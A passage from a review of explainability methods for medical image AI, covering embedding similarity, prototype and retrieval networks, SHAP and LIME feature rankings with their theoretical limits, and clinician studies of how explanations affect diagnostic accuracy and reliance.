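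In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) analysed when training leaves the axes of an embedding free to stretch. They studied linear models, of the kind used to recommend films, whose predictions depend on the product of two learned matrices. Training usually penalises large weights. If the penalty applies only to the product, any axis can stretch in one matrix as long as the other compensates. One permitted solution gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of zero without changing the predictions.

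If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as in the weight decay common in deep learning, the cosine similarities are unique, but Steck and colleagues point out that they aren't necessarily the best. The penalty sets the scale, and it has nothing to do with which patients a doctor would consider alike.

Their proof covers only linear models. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties, but they don't demonstrate this. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (June 2026) also treats the reliability of cosine similarity as dependent on the encoder, and offers a simple way to check it.

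The remedies Steck and colleagues suggest include training the model on cosine similarity from the start and standardising the data before training. Prototype networks have less of this problem because, as in the first remedy, training uses their similarities. These feed directly into the diagnosis, so stretching an axis would usually change the predictions, and training therefore constrains the scale. A retrieval system added to a finished classifier has no such constraint. Its developer should at least report how a score of 0.93 compares with the scores of randomly chosen pairs of X-rays, because in some embeddings nearly every pair may score above 0.9.

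### Comparing whole images with exact pixel maps

*SIC* (2025), by Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Keep the Faith*, describes a network that does not enlarge a grid. Its score for each class is a fixed constant plus the sum of the new image's similarities to a few support images of that class. During training, the software clusters the embeddings of each class and picks the image nearest the centre of each cluster as a support image. Users compare whole images, so they have fewer explanations to check than with ten prototypes per class.

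An earlier design put the similarities through a softmax, so some training image always appeared similar, even if the new image was unlike all of them. SIC uses no softmax here, so its similarities can all be low.

For the pixel maps, SIC uses B-cos layers, which replace the usual operations of a neural network with ones that can be written as a matrix multiplied by the input. The whole network then amounts to

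f(x) = W(x) · x

where x is the image and W(x) is a matrix that the network computes afresh for each image. Multiplying each pixel by its entry in the matrix gives that pixel's contribution, and the contributions add up to the output. Wolf and colleagues prove that these maps satisfy the axioms that ProtoPNet's maps violate.

A clinician can't use the proof to predict exactly how far the class score would fall if the drain were hidden. W(x) depends on the image, so hiding the drain changes the matrix as well as the pixels, and the fall may differ from the contribution on the map. A removal test is therefore still necessary. Wolf and colleagues ran one on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose beaks, wings and other parts researchers can remove. SIC scored 0.72 on the measure of whether a part's importance matched the effect of removing it, about 4 points below a network that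 classifies small regions separately. SIC beat ProtoPNet and an ordinary B-cos network on eight of the nine measures.

On chest X-rays, SIC's balanced accuracy was at most 0.65 points below that of ordinary networks. Wolf and colleagues checked the explanations for these X-rays only by eye, comparing the maps with boxes that mark lung opacities. They saw considerable overlap, but the maps for some support images covered most of the X-ray and were hard to interpret. The evidence that SIC's maps are faithful therefore comes mainly from a proof and from tests on images of artificial birds.

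The support images did help them find a fault. One image contributed almost nothing to two correct diagnoses but a lot to a wrong one, and its map covered most of the X-ray. They found that its embedding lay very close to that of a support image from the opposite class. The network had not separated the two classes well in that region.

### Prototypes with names

A radiologist shown part of an earlier X-ray as a prototype still has to guess what it represents. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) link each prototype to a named concept, such as fluid in the lung or an enlarged heart.

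Their network first learns to predict the concepts from labelled images. For each concept, it uses a heatmap to collect the embeddings that seem to represent that concept, then learns a few prototypes from them. For a new X-ray, it computes the cosine similarity between each prototype and every position in the grid, and keeps the highest value for each. A final layer predicts the disease from these values. In one example, similarities of 0.85 for fluid in the left lung and 0.88 for an abnormal heart size lead to a diagnosis of pulmonary oedema, or excess fluid in the lungs. Training also uses cosine similarity, as Steck and colleagues recommend.

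Doctors can correct the network in three ways. Before it goes into use, they can delete prototypes that represent shortcuts. When reading an X-ray, they can reject a concept, which sets all its similarities to zero, or draw boxes around regions that the network should use or ignore. The diagnosis then changes accordingly. In contrast, rejecting a case that was retrieved after the diagnosis has no effect on the classifier.

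Huy and colleagues report F1 scores up to 4.5% higher than earlier interpretable methods on three medical datasets, but these scores only measure accuracy. Naming the prototypes creates a new risk. The names come from the image labels, so if most X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" contain a drain, a prototype with that name could represent the drain. Doctors who inspect the prototype may notice a drain, but they would probably miss a difference in image format. The objection in *Keep the Faith* also applies to the similarity maps, because they too come from a grid of embeddings.

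The method needs concept labels for the training images, which many hospitals don't have.

### Tracing a similarity to pairs of regions

Similarity depends on two images, so an explanation should ideally show which part of one matched which part of the other. Zheng, Karanam and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Similarity Attention*, find the entries on which the two embeddings agree, then use a method like Grad-CAM to draw a heatmap for each image of the regions that produced those entries. If the rim of air and the drain are bright in both X-rays, the user can guess that air matched air and drain matched drain, but the maps don't show it.

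BiLRP, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced, scores pairs of regions. It applies to similarity scores that are dot products of two embeddings. For every entry k, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the entry's value among the regions of each image. It then multiplies the two sets of shares and adds up the products:

R = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

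Here Φₖ(x) is entry k of the embedding of image x, and ⊗ multiplies every share from one image by every share from the other.

For example, our patient's X-ray might have the embedding (1, 2) and a retrieved X-ray (0.5, 3), which gives a similarity (dot product) of 6.5. In both images, the first entry comes entirely from the rim of air. The second comes from the drain and the heart, which contribute 1.8 and 0.2 in our patient's X-ray and 2.5 and 0.5 in the retrieved one. The pair of air regions accounts for 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the similarity, and the pair of drains for 1.8 × 2.5 = 4.5. The two pairings of one image's drain with the other's heart account for 1.4 in total, and the pair of hearts for 0.1. The clinician would learn that the software retrieved this case mostly because both patients have a drain.

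Two X-rays with 196 patches each form 38,416 patch pairs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which uses BiLRP to look for misleading cues in learned embeddings, describes the typical result as a diagram with lines between the two images. A clinic would have to display only the strongest lines, and could miss a similarity that many weak pairs produced together.

BiLRP is still an approximation. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes relevance propagation as a linear approximation of the network around a reference input. It compares BiLRP with integrated Jacobians, which also score pairs but work more like integrated gradients. A developer could check either method on a medical network by hiding the drain in both X-rays and measuring how far their similarity falls.

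### Retrieving similar chest X-rays

Radiologists consider two cases similar when they show the same disease at a similar stage. X-rays of two patients with the same build and posture may match in most pixels but be useless for comparison if their diseases differ. Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*, tested whether heatmaps or attention could focus the search for similar images on the disease.

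They compared four methods on X-rays from a large public collection:

- **Pixel similarity.** A standard formula compares the images directly, without a neural network.
- **Ordinary retrieval.** A convolutional network learns to detect the disease, and the software measures distances between its embeddings of 1,024 numbers.
- **Retrieval guided by explanation.** The software draws a heatmap of each X-ray with a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. A second network learns to detect the disease from the heatmaps alone, and the software compares that network's embeddings.
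- **Retrieval guided by attention.** The network contains attention modules that weight its features by position and by type.

An experienced radiologist ranked ten archive images by their similarity to each test image. Ten of the test images were for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and five were for possible pneumonia. Silva and colleagues scored each method by how well its order agreed with the radiologist's, giving the top positions more weight. Two other radiologists ranked the same images for each disease.

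Explanation-guided retrieval agreed most closely with the main radiologist for both effusion and pneumonia, and about as closely as the other radiologists did. Attention-guided retrieval came second for effusion but did worse than ordinary retrieval for pneumonia. Pixel similarity was worst for both.

With so few test images, the order of the three neural methods could easily change in a larger study. The explanation-guided method scored above 0.88 for all but one of the pneumonia images, where 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a random order of ten images would average about 0.70 by the formula Silva and colleagues used.

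The best classifier was not always the best at retrieval. For pneumonia, the attention network had the highest F1 score (0.655, against 0.645 for the explanation-guided network and 0.620 for the ordinary one), but it did worse at retrieval than the ordinary network. A network can separate sick patients from healthy ones without ranking the sick ones by severity, and none of these networks was trained on rankings.

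These results support retrieval as a way to find useful cases, but they don't show that the cases explain a diagnosis. The radiologists judged similarity between patients, not what the classifier used. The explanation-guided embeddings also come from the second network, so they don't directly describe the classifier that read the original X-ray. Silva and colleagues chose the heatmap method partly because its maps agreed best with what their radiologist considered relevant, a criterion that favors plausible maps. They acknowledge that the heatmaps may also focus on confounding information. If the first network relies on chest drains, for example, its heatmaps will mark the drains, and the search will return other patients with drains.

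## Ranked feature lists

A ranked feature list names the properties that mattered to the diagnosis, whereas a doctor given a heatmap or a similar case has to work them out. The list might put tumour volume first, then the patient's age, then a measure of texture, with a number for the importance of each. These numbers depend heavily on how the software defines importance.

### Where the features come from

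Most lists for medical images contain radiomic features, which are measurements that software takes from part of a scan using fixed formulas. A person or a segmentation network first outlines the tumour. The software then measures its shape (such as volume and diameter), its first-order statistics (how bright its points are, regardless of position) and its texture (how bright and dark points are arranged). It usually repeats many of these measurements on filtered copies of the scan, which makes the list long. *Beyond Gate Weights* (Liang, Bhattacharjee and Campbell, 2026) began with 386 features for each kidney tumour on CT and kept 73, after discarding those that depended on who had drawn the outline, barely varied between patients or nearly duplicated another feature.

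Other lists add clinical variables, such as age or a blood test result, or concepts that a network has predicted from the image, such as a spiculated margin. The features can also be regions of the image, and a heatmap then usually displays the ranking. Pesapane and colleagues found that three of the fourteen mammography studies they reviewed relied mainly on feature-level explanations. They note that developers also apply SHAP to signatures that a deep network extracts, which need not correspond to anything a radiologist could measure.

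### How the software ranks them

SHAP is based on Shapley values, which Wolf and colleagues also used to repair prototype heatmaps. The rule comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep the patient's values and the software fills in the others. The Shapley value of feature i is

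φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The factor with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore averages the feature's effect over all orders, and the values for all features add up to the winnings.

With 73 features there are about 9 × 10²¹ possible sets of features, so SHAP normally has to approximate the Shapley values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared SHAP's results with exact values on simple classifiers and found that the two rankings almost never matched. To rank features for a whole group of patients, developers typically average the absolute SHAP values, as *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes.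 Without absolute values, the positive and negative values of a feature that raised the risk for some patients and lowered it for others could cancel out.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016, makes many altered copies of one patient's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs by minimising

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼzⱼ ]²

where f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z, and π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients bⱼ provide the ranking, and an extra penalty can keep the list short. LIME makes new random copies each time, so *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* warns that two runs on the same patient can produce different rankings.

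Permutation importance is calculated for a group of patients. The software shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how much the model's performance falls. Unlike SHAP and LIME, this method requires the true diagnoses. A feature that changes the output a lot without making it more accurate can have a high SHAP value but a permutation importance near zero.

Some developers rank inputs by learned attention weights, which can misrank them because the weights leave out the content they multiply.

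### One tumour, two rankings

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a tumour will come back, using only its volume. The feature table also lists the diameter, which is perfectly correlated with volume in these patients. The model outputs 0.8 for our patient and 0.4 on average, so there is a difference of 0.4 to divide between the two features.

To do this, SHAP needs the output when only the diameter is known. It can fill in the missing volume independently, by drawing from all patients, which gives an average output of 0.4. Or it can fill in the volume conditionally, by drawing only from patients with the same diameter. These patients all have the same volume as our patient, so the output is 0.8.

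| | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature known | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Output with only volume known | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Output with only diameter known | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Output with both known | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of volume | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value of diameter | 0 | 0.2 |

With independent filling, volume adds 0.4 whether it comes before or after diameter. With conditional filling, whichever feature comes first adds 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.2 on average.

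Independent filling shows which inputs the model used in its calculation. Editing the diameter in the table would not change the output, so the diameter's score of zero is faithful. Merrick and Taly prove in *The Explanation Game* (2019) that this kind of filling gives a score of zero to any feature the model does not use. Conditional filling shows which measurements carry information about the output. A doctor who knew only the diameter could predict the model's output exactly, so the diameter deserves credit in that sense, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model had used it.

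Filling in features independently can produce impossible tumours, such as one with a diameter of five centimetres and the volume of a pea. That does no harm here because the model does not use diameter. A model that used both features might give strange outputs for such tumours, as an image classifier might for an X-ray with a grey square on it.

### Disagreement about the same case

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They also compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and everyday photographs. For a network with only seven input features, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several individual cases. For most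 pairs of methods on news articles, fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words had the same rank in both lists.

The methods agreed much better in some settings. On photographs, SHAP and LIME had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both ranked the same large regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image) ranked individual pixels, and their rank correlation was only 0.001.

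The methods probably disagree partly because they measure different things. On the data about defendants and loans, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. A plain gradient measures only the effect of small changes in a feature, while gradient × input estimates how much the feature's present value contributed to the output. If a model computes 5a + 0.1b for a patient with a = 0 and b = 10, a has the larger gradient, but only b contributes to the result. Both rankings are correct, but users could not tell from a list headed "importance" which one they were seeing.

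Krishna and colleagues also asked people who work with such methods to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

More recent medical studies have found much closer agreement between methods. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 between SHAP and integrated gradients on the clinical data of two groups of patients. In *MAC-Net* (2026), which predicts cognitive test scores from functional MRI, three gradient-based methods had correlations above 0.996. But such agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because related methods can be wrong in the same way. The three methods in *MAC-Net* would give identical results for any linear model if they used a baseline of zero.

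### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A positive SHAP value for tumour volume can be no better than a guess at whether a larger tumour would have raised the predicted risk, though people often read it as showing this. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

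An example with a single feature, tumour volume, shows why. Suppose two models both give our patient a risk of 0.5, and the risk rises identically in both if the tumour is slightly larger. Their average outputs are 0.3 and 0.7 because they differ on much larger or smaller tumours. Completeness then requires the scores for volume to be +0.2 and −0.2, and a reader would probably conclude from these that the models respond in opposite ways to a small change in this patient's tumour.

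The theorem requires that some baseline cases lie outside the range of values the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not. Under these conditions, no rule that relies only on the scores can guarantee a higher sum of sensitivity and specificity than guessing, which achieves 1.

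This is a guarantee about the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They tested whether the scores showed which way a feature moved the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tables, but no method did on images. The image test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features, and one pixel rarely matters much.

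The theorem shows that SHAP's division of the output doesn't reveal what would happen if a feature changed. It doesn't show that the division is wrong. A developer can find out what would happen by changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with a sensitivity above 90% and no false alarms. For a model that uses a few dozen measurements, testing one feature should take far fewer runs.

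*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. By this definition, SHAP values are not informative about decision trees in general, but they are informative about trees known to be shallow. A ranked list of SHAP values could therefore be more useful if the developer also disclosed how simple the model is.

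### Can an irrelevant feature come first?

Huang and Marques-Silva object even to exactly calculated Shapley values. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no features, A and B. The patient in the example has both. The model outputs 1 whenever A is present, regardless of B. When A is absent, it outputs 1.5 with B and −0.5 without it.

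If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.75. It is 1 when only A is known, 1.25 when only B is known and 1 when both are known. The Shapley values are then

A: ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

B: ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The list would rank B first, although A alone determines this patient's output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

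The arithmetic is right, but whether it reveals a flaw depends on what the score is meant to measure. The model uses B for patients without A, and the Shapley value compares our patient with them. B's score therefore helps explain why the output is above average. But a doctor who asks why the model made this diagnosis probably wants to know which feature determined the output, and the score doesn't show that.

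Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but redefine v(S) as 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. A then gets 1 and B gets 0. They compared the top five features from their tool, nuSHAP, with those from SHAP on eleven datasets. The average overlap, weighted toward the top ranks, ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on iris flower measurements. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which seems too strong for the iris data. The new definition also needs a threshold when the output is a probability, because almost any change to a measurement will shift the probability slightly.

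### Rankings that change with retraining or new data

If a network receives both volume and diameter, it can rely on either, and chance events in training may decide which. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such interchangeable features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" now means that every feature is placed in order. If the network relies more on volume after one training run and more on diameter after the next, a faithful ranking has to change too. The only options are to accept the change or report a tie. When the features are exactly interchangeable, retraining reverses their order half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

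They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which cut the rate of reversals to below 1%, and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. The averaged list shows which features this kind of training tends to favour. But if a hospital uses only one of the 25 models, that model's own list, though unstable, describes it better than the average does, because the models themselves differ. *Integration of clinical, pathological, radiological, and transcriptomic data improves prediction*, a study of immunotherapy for lung cancer, averages SHAP values over 100 rounds of cross-validation. Averaging suits the study's aim of finding which data are useful, but it doesn't suit explaining one model's prediction for one patient.

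How much a feature list changes when a model is retrained also depends on the type of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), a non-medical study, compared the top five features of retrained models by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. The average was 0.38 for a neural network, which corresponds to two or three shared features, and about 0.8 for two kinds of tree ensemble.

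Rankings can also change with the patients. In *MAC-Net*, the methods agreed almost perfectly, but the exact order varied with the part of the data used for training. In the Alzheimer's study, a score on a short memory and thinking test came first in both groups of patients, but the order of the less important features changed. *Externally validated explainable machine learning for postoperative recurrence prediction in early-stage NSCLC* reports a bigger change, in which a measure of lung function ranked second by SHAP but eighth of ten by permutation importance, with an average importance of −0.001. The study attributes this to instability, but the model could also have used the measure a lot without becoming more accurate.

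Scanners are another source of variation. According to the review *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026), shape and first-order features generally stay similar when a scan is repeated, but texture features are very sensitive to noise and resolution. A texture feature might therefore rank high at one hospital and low at another even if the tumours are alike. Scans also contain traces of their origin. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) cites work by Wachinger and colleagues, who identified which of 17 studies a brain scan came from with 71.5% accuracy.

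A feature can rank high consistently because of such traces. Sodonougbo, Schnieders and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Prognostic Radiomic Features?*, used three techniques to look for features linked to survival in 705 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Of 463 features, one survival test selected 99 and another selected 72, and the researchers took the top 20 from SHAP. Only five features were in all three sets:

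- the patient's age
- a texture measurement from the tissue around the tumour
- the number of separate pieces in the outline of that tissue
- the maximum brightness of the MRI image, in two versions.

The brightness maximum isn't restricted to the tumour, so Sodonougbo and colleagues suspect that it is a proxy for the scanner, the scanning protocol or the group of patients. Two of the five most consistent "tumour" features may therefore be shortcuts. The number of shared features also depended on an arbitrary cutoff, falling to two with SHAP's top 10 and rising to nine with its top 50.

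### Lists that explain only part of a model

The kidney study by Liang and colleagues shows how a list can accurately describe one part of a network without explaining its diagnosis. Their network distinguished clear cell kidney cancer from other types by combining an embedding of the CT scan with the 73 radiomic features, using a gate (a set of learned weights between 0 and 1) to control the mix. On 60 test patients, the gate gave radiomics an average weight of 0.823, so a ranking by weight would have put radiomics well ahead of the image.

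The final layer was linear, so Liang and colleagues could split the class score exactly into an image term and a radiomics term. On average, the radiomics term made up only 14.8% of the two terms' combined size. Its AUROC alone was 0.519, barely better than chance, compared with 0.827 for the whole network.

They then ranked the 73 features by permutation importance, integrated gradients and a method based on Shapley values. All three put the same texture measurement first, and shuffling it lowered the radiomics term's AUROC by 0.043. But the radiomics term could hardly tell the two groups of cancer apart, so the rankings explain little about how the network separated them. They also miss some of the radiomic features' influence, because these features set the gate for the image term as well. In 41 patients from another collection, a different feature came first, but only two of these patients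 had a cancer other than clear cell, too few to support a conclusion.

Predicted concepts have a similar limitation. The mammography network of Barnett and colleagues predicts cancer from three margin scores with known weights, so a ranked list of those scores could be exactly faithful to the last step. But the list wouldn't show why the network scored the margin as spiculated, and the mammography machine might have partly influenced that score. Features from a separate radiomics model trained on the same diagnoses may not explain a deep network either, because the two models may agree on most patients while relying on different evidence. To find out whether the deep network uses tumour size, a developer would have to change the size of the tumour in the image and rerun the network.

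### Why rank is not cause

A faithful list shows which features the model used, but those features need not have caused the disease. If the features for our pneumothorax patient included the presence of a chest drain, the drain might well rank first. Removing it would lower the predicted probability but harm the patient. In *MAC-Net*, age ranked first for all three cognitive scores because the participants were still developing and the scores were not adjusted for age. That ranking is correct, but we learn nothing new about the brain from it.

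A real cause can also rank low. The model may get the same information from a correlated feature, or the cause may not help tell patients apart because nearly everyone in the data was exposed to it.

Some researchers now limit their claims accordingly. *Impact of Radiomics Parameters and Clinical Integration on Prognostication*, a study of head and neck cancer at several centres, uses SHAP only to describe the model and does not present the top features as validated biomarkers. Sodonougbo and colleagues give another reason for caution about their own SHAP ranking. Their model's survival predictions were wrong by 244 days on average, in a disease where median survival is about 15 months, so even a perfectly faithful feature ranking would mostly describe a poor predictor.

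## What clinicians do when they are shown an explanation

A faithful explanation may make no difference to a diagnosis, because the clinician can ignore it, misread it or accept it without checking. An unfaithful explanation may even help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose users score better when they are given made-up explanations. Only experiments with clinicians can show what happens in practice, and many of these experiments can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI itself.

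### Separating the explanation from the AI

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers must compare clinicians who see the AI's diagnosis and the explanation with clinicians who see only the diagnosis. A comparison with unaided clinicians measures the combined effect of the diagnosis and the explanation, and the diagnosis alone may account for most of any improvement.

Researchers also need separate results for correct and incorrect advice. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the explanation's average effect on accuracy is

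effect = p × (change when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (change when the AI is wrong)

Suppose a heatmap only makes doctors more willing to accept the AI's suggestions. They get 4 more cases right out of every 100 that the AI gets right, and 4 more wrong out of every 100 that it gets wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises by 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2 percentage points. The heatmap seems successful, although it has increased automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. At a hospital with unfamiliar equipment, where the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same heatmap would lower accuracy by 0.8 points.

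A lung cancer study from February 2026 shows how a result can mislead without these comparisons. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time.

No radiologist read the images with the model's diagnosis but without a heatmap. The model made only seven errors on 912 test images, so a radiologist who inferred its diagnosis from the heatmap and always agreed would have scored above 99%. The radiologists had also seen every image before, and Nady and colleagues mention no gap between the two readings, so familiarity could explain some of the improvement in both speed and accuracy.

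The test images came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each, and every image from a patient had the same label. A radiologist who recognised one patient's cancer could therefore get dozens of images right. The model was also so rarely wrong that the study had almost no chance of detecting automation bias.

Other studies solve one of these problems but not the rest. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, 13 clinicians waited three months before reading 100 images again with AI support, in a new random order. This guards much better against clinicians remembering the images, but they saw no heatmaps, so the study measures only the effect of the AI support. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested several kinds of explanation, but only with correct advice from a mock-up algorithm. The paper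 acknowledges that incorrect advice could impair performance.

### A model trained to be biased

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study, published in JAMA in 2023, in which the university's researchers tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease that restricts airflow).

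The clinicians diagnosed two of the cases without AI, with an accuracy of 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). Six other cases came with ratings from an AI. Three of these used a standard model, and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the ratings and 226 to see heatmaps as well.

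The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| AI model | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps | Effect of the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | +1.5 |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | +2.3 (−2.7 to 7.2) |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. Heatmaps seem to have recovered about a fifth of that loss. This could be due to chance, but the confidence interval extends to 7.2 points, so the study doesn't rule out a considerable benefit. The extra 1.5 points from adding heatmaps to the standard model are also weak evidence, because the intervals with and without heatmaps overlap heavily.

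These results give little reason to expect that clinicians will reject a diagnosis when the heatmap shows a bad reason for it. According to the University of Michigan, the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician who sees a bright patch over bone has to work out that the model may be responding to bone density, that low bone density is a sign of age, and that age is raising the rating for pneumonia. The participants were not radiologists, who might have noticed the problem more often.

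### Boxes compared with prototype X-rays

Another randomised experiment, from 2022, compared two kinds of explanation. The participants, 220 US physicians including 132 radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant that was right about six and wrong about two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

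When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes got 92.8% of diagnoses right, compared with 85.3% for those who saw prototypes. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with prototypes. That 2.5-point difference could easily be due to chance, because only about a quarter of the readings involved wrong advice. The drop in accuracy was much larger than any difference between explanations. Harder X-rays can't account for the drop, because the researchers chose at random which ones came with wrong advice.

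The effect of the boxes also depended on the confidence the assistant displayed. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with prototypes only if the displayed confidence was low, while the other physicians did so only if it was high.

Physicians accepted advice faster when it came with a box on the image, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers call this reliance without verification. It saves time and probably helps when the AI is right, but it may also let more errors through. Ratings of the advice did not clearly differ between the two explanations, so the physicians may not have noticed how the format affected them.

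Everyone in this experiment saw some explanation, so it can't show whether boxes or prototypes are better than a plain diagnosis.

### How ten clinicians used the same prototypes

The prototypes in that experiment were chosen by hand to imitate an AI. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used explanations from a real prototype network, an adapted ProtoPNet. The network estimates gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from an ultrasound image of the fetal head.

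Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least 24 hours apart. They worked first unaided, then with the model's estimate, and then with the estimate plus heatmaps and matching parts of training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanations. The second improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.6), and practice may also have contributed to it, because everyone completed the stages in the same order.

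The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its estimates. They were not used to judging age by eye, because sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart.

The average also hides large differences between participants. Six improved with explanations and four got worse. The table gives six examples, with a paraphrase of each participant's comment. A negative number means that the error fell.

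| Change in average error, in days | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|
| −7.1 | They showed where the model was looking, which improved trust and understanding. |
| −7.1 | They suggested where to look, but were sometimes completely off. |
| −0.2 | They were very confusing and often seemed unrelated to the image. |
| +0.4 | They were not very useful, since proof of the algorithm's accuracy would be enough. |
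| +4.4 | They removed any interest in what the algorithm thought. |
| +4.6 | It was interesting to see how the AI had reached its estimate. |

Participants who found the explanations helpful generally improved more, but they gave this opinion after the last stage. Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues had recorded beforehand, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit. Some of the variation in improvement is probably chance, since nobody repeated a stage under the same conditions.

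### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They measured trust with a questionnaire. One of their measures of reliance was the weight of advice:

weight = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 30 weeks, sees that the model estimates 26 and changes her answer to 27, she has moved three of the four weeks toward the model's estimate, so the weight is 3/4 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she copied it. The average weight was 0.65 with the model's estimate alone and 0.71 with explanations, which is not a significant difference. Again, individuals varied widely. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

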